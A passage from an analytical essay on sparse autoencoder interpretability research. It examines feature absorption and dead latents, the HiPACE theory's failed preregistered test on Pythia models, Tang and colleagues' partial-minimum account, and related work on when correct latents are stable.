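However, a correct L0 removes the reward for absorption without discouraging it. In the earlier example with "short", using separate latents required an average of 1.2 active latents, and absorption required 1.0. An SAE limited to 1.1 should therefore learn absorption. An SAE allowed 1.2 can reconstruct everything either way, so its loss doesn't favor the correct solution, whereas Matryoshka training does.

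The design also mattered in experiments where L0 was right. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data with equally common features, every SAE had the true L0, yet only TopK recovered the features. In *Sparse but Wrong*, JumpReLU did much better than BatchTopK on sparse probing at high L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this is because JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each latent. At an L0 of 750, they saw signs that some BatchTopK latents fired too often and others too rarely. If so, no single L0 suits every latent, and choosing a better L0 can't fully replace a better design.

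### A boundary that failed its first test

HiPACE is a theory of when one latent for a family of concepts replaces the separate latents for its members. It offers a more precise prediction than either of the other two, because Zhang and colleagues derived its threshold for the sparsity penalty without fitting any constants.

Their first check covered 30 combinations of family size and the size of each child's own part, and the switch came within 15% of the predicted penalty in all of them. This was a limited test, because it compared the computed costs of the same two solutions on generated inputs. It confirms the algebra and shows that the most common number of active children can stand in for the full range. When the group trained TopK SAEs, the switch came within one step of the prediction in 12 of 16 settings. The four misses all involved families of 16, where the SAEs kept a parent latent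 as well as latents for what was specific to each child.

Before testing the language model Pythia-160M, the group registered a prediction that families with a higher threshold would show less absorption, with a rank correlation of −0.6 or below. The measured correlation was +0.41. Further tests gave +0.12 on another part of the same model and +0.49 on the larger Pythia-410M.

The mismatch was partly due to the measure, which counted how often a family's members shared the same strongest latent. This happens more often by chance in small families. But correcting for it brought the correlations close to zero, not to the predicted value. The registered test also used family size in the formula, whereas the theorem concerns the number of children active at once. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the theory did not transfer under this measure, and leave open whether it would under a better one.

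The success on new families of nouns, described earlier, came after this failure. The group had derived the threshold but fitted the new measure to other families, with a different version for each of two layers, so the success doesn't test the threshold. The group's interventions don't isolate a parent latent either. Adding the parent's direction to the model's activations raised the model's score for the right category by 0.052 logits, and so did adding the child's direction.

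### Two known faults from one cause

In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) try to derive several of the known faults together, tracing absorption and dead latents to the shape of the reconstruction loss. Their central idea is the *partial minimum*, a point where changing only the encoder or only the decoder can't lower the loss, although a better solution exists elsewhere.

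The simplest example has two perpendicular features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur together, and two latents, only one of which can fire at a time. The first latent fires on both features and outputs (½, ½), which gives each feature a squared error of ½. The second never fires. The average of the two features is the best output for this encoder, and 1 is the best activation for this decoder. The dead latent gets no gradient, so training can stay at this point in the loss, which explains both the latent with two meanings and the dead one.

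The group proves that a partial minimum exists for every way an encoder can divide the features among latents, as long as some latent covers at least two features. For a family such as dog breeds, one of these divisions has a latent for Border Collies and another for the remaining breeds. The group identifies this division with absorption.

Deriving two known faults from one cause can add content even without a new fact, as Copernicus's explanation of Mars did. Like him, Tang and colleagues adjusted nothing to fit what they explained. But on Zahar's condition neither fault can support their theory, because they set out to explain both. A more serious problem is that the theorem allows too much. Copernicus's theory implied that Mars must be brightest when it moves backwards, whereas the theorem provides a partial minimum for absorption and for almost any other grouping of features, including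 ones nobody has seen, and doesn't predict which of them training will reach.

The derivation also relies on an approximation that the paper justifies for inputs with about one active feature, but the group's own artificial benchmark has about ten per input (1,000 features, each active about 1% of the time). The derivation also gives absorption a different cause from the original study's. For Tang and colleagues, absorption is a trap with a higher loss than the correct solution, whereas for Chanin and colleagues it lowers the loss. Starting an SAE at the correct solution can distinguish the two explanations, because a trap elsewhere should then do no harm. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did this with too low an L0, the SAE moved away from the correct solution. Their experiment concerned correlated features, not absorption itself, but it shows that training can produce wrong latents without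 a trap.

Under this theory, training fails because many different dictionaries reconstruct equally well, so fixing some latents to known feature directions should help the SAE find the others. On the artificial benchmark, this raised the share of *other* features recovered from 84.9% to 87.6% for TopK and from 84.8% to 89.4% for BatchTopK. The gain is small, and we would expect supplying correct answers to help somewhat under many other theories. The group also showed that resampling dead latents lowered the loss of an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, but that was already the purpose of resampling.

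*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) comes closer to predicting when a fault must appear. It derives a condition under which correct latents are stable, roughly that switching one feature off leaves the possible values of the others unchanged. A parent and child break this condition because the child can't be active when the parent is off. In simulations with two latents, the SAE kept the correct features only where the condition held. The condition therefore rules out some outcomes, but so far only for artificial data. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026), by contrast, calculates how much absorption lowers the loss in a specified model, which makes the 2024 explanation more precise without extending it.

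A theory that gives the two faults a common cause would be more informative about real SAEs if it also predicted how the faults vary together. There is weak evidence of such a relation in SAEBench, where the first ReLU SAEs had many dead latents and little absorption. Tang and colleagues neither derived nor tested this relation, though their account could fit it, because giving Border Collies their own latent takes one more live latent.
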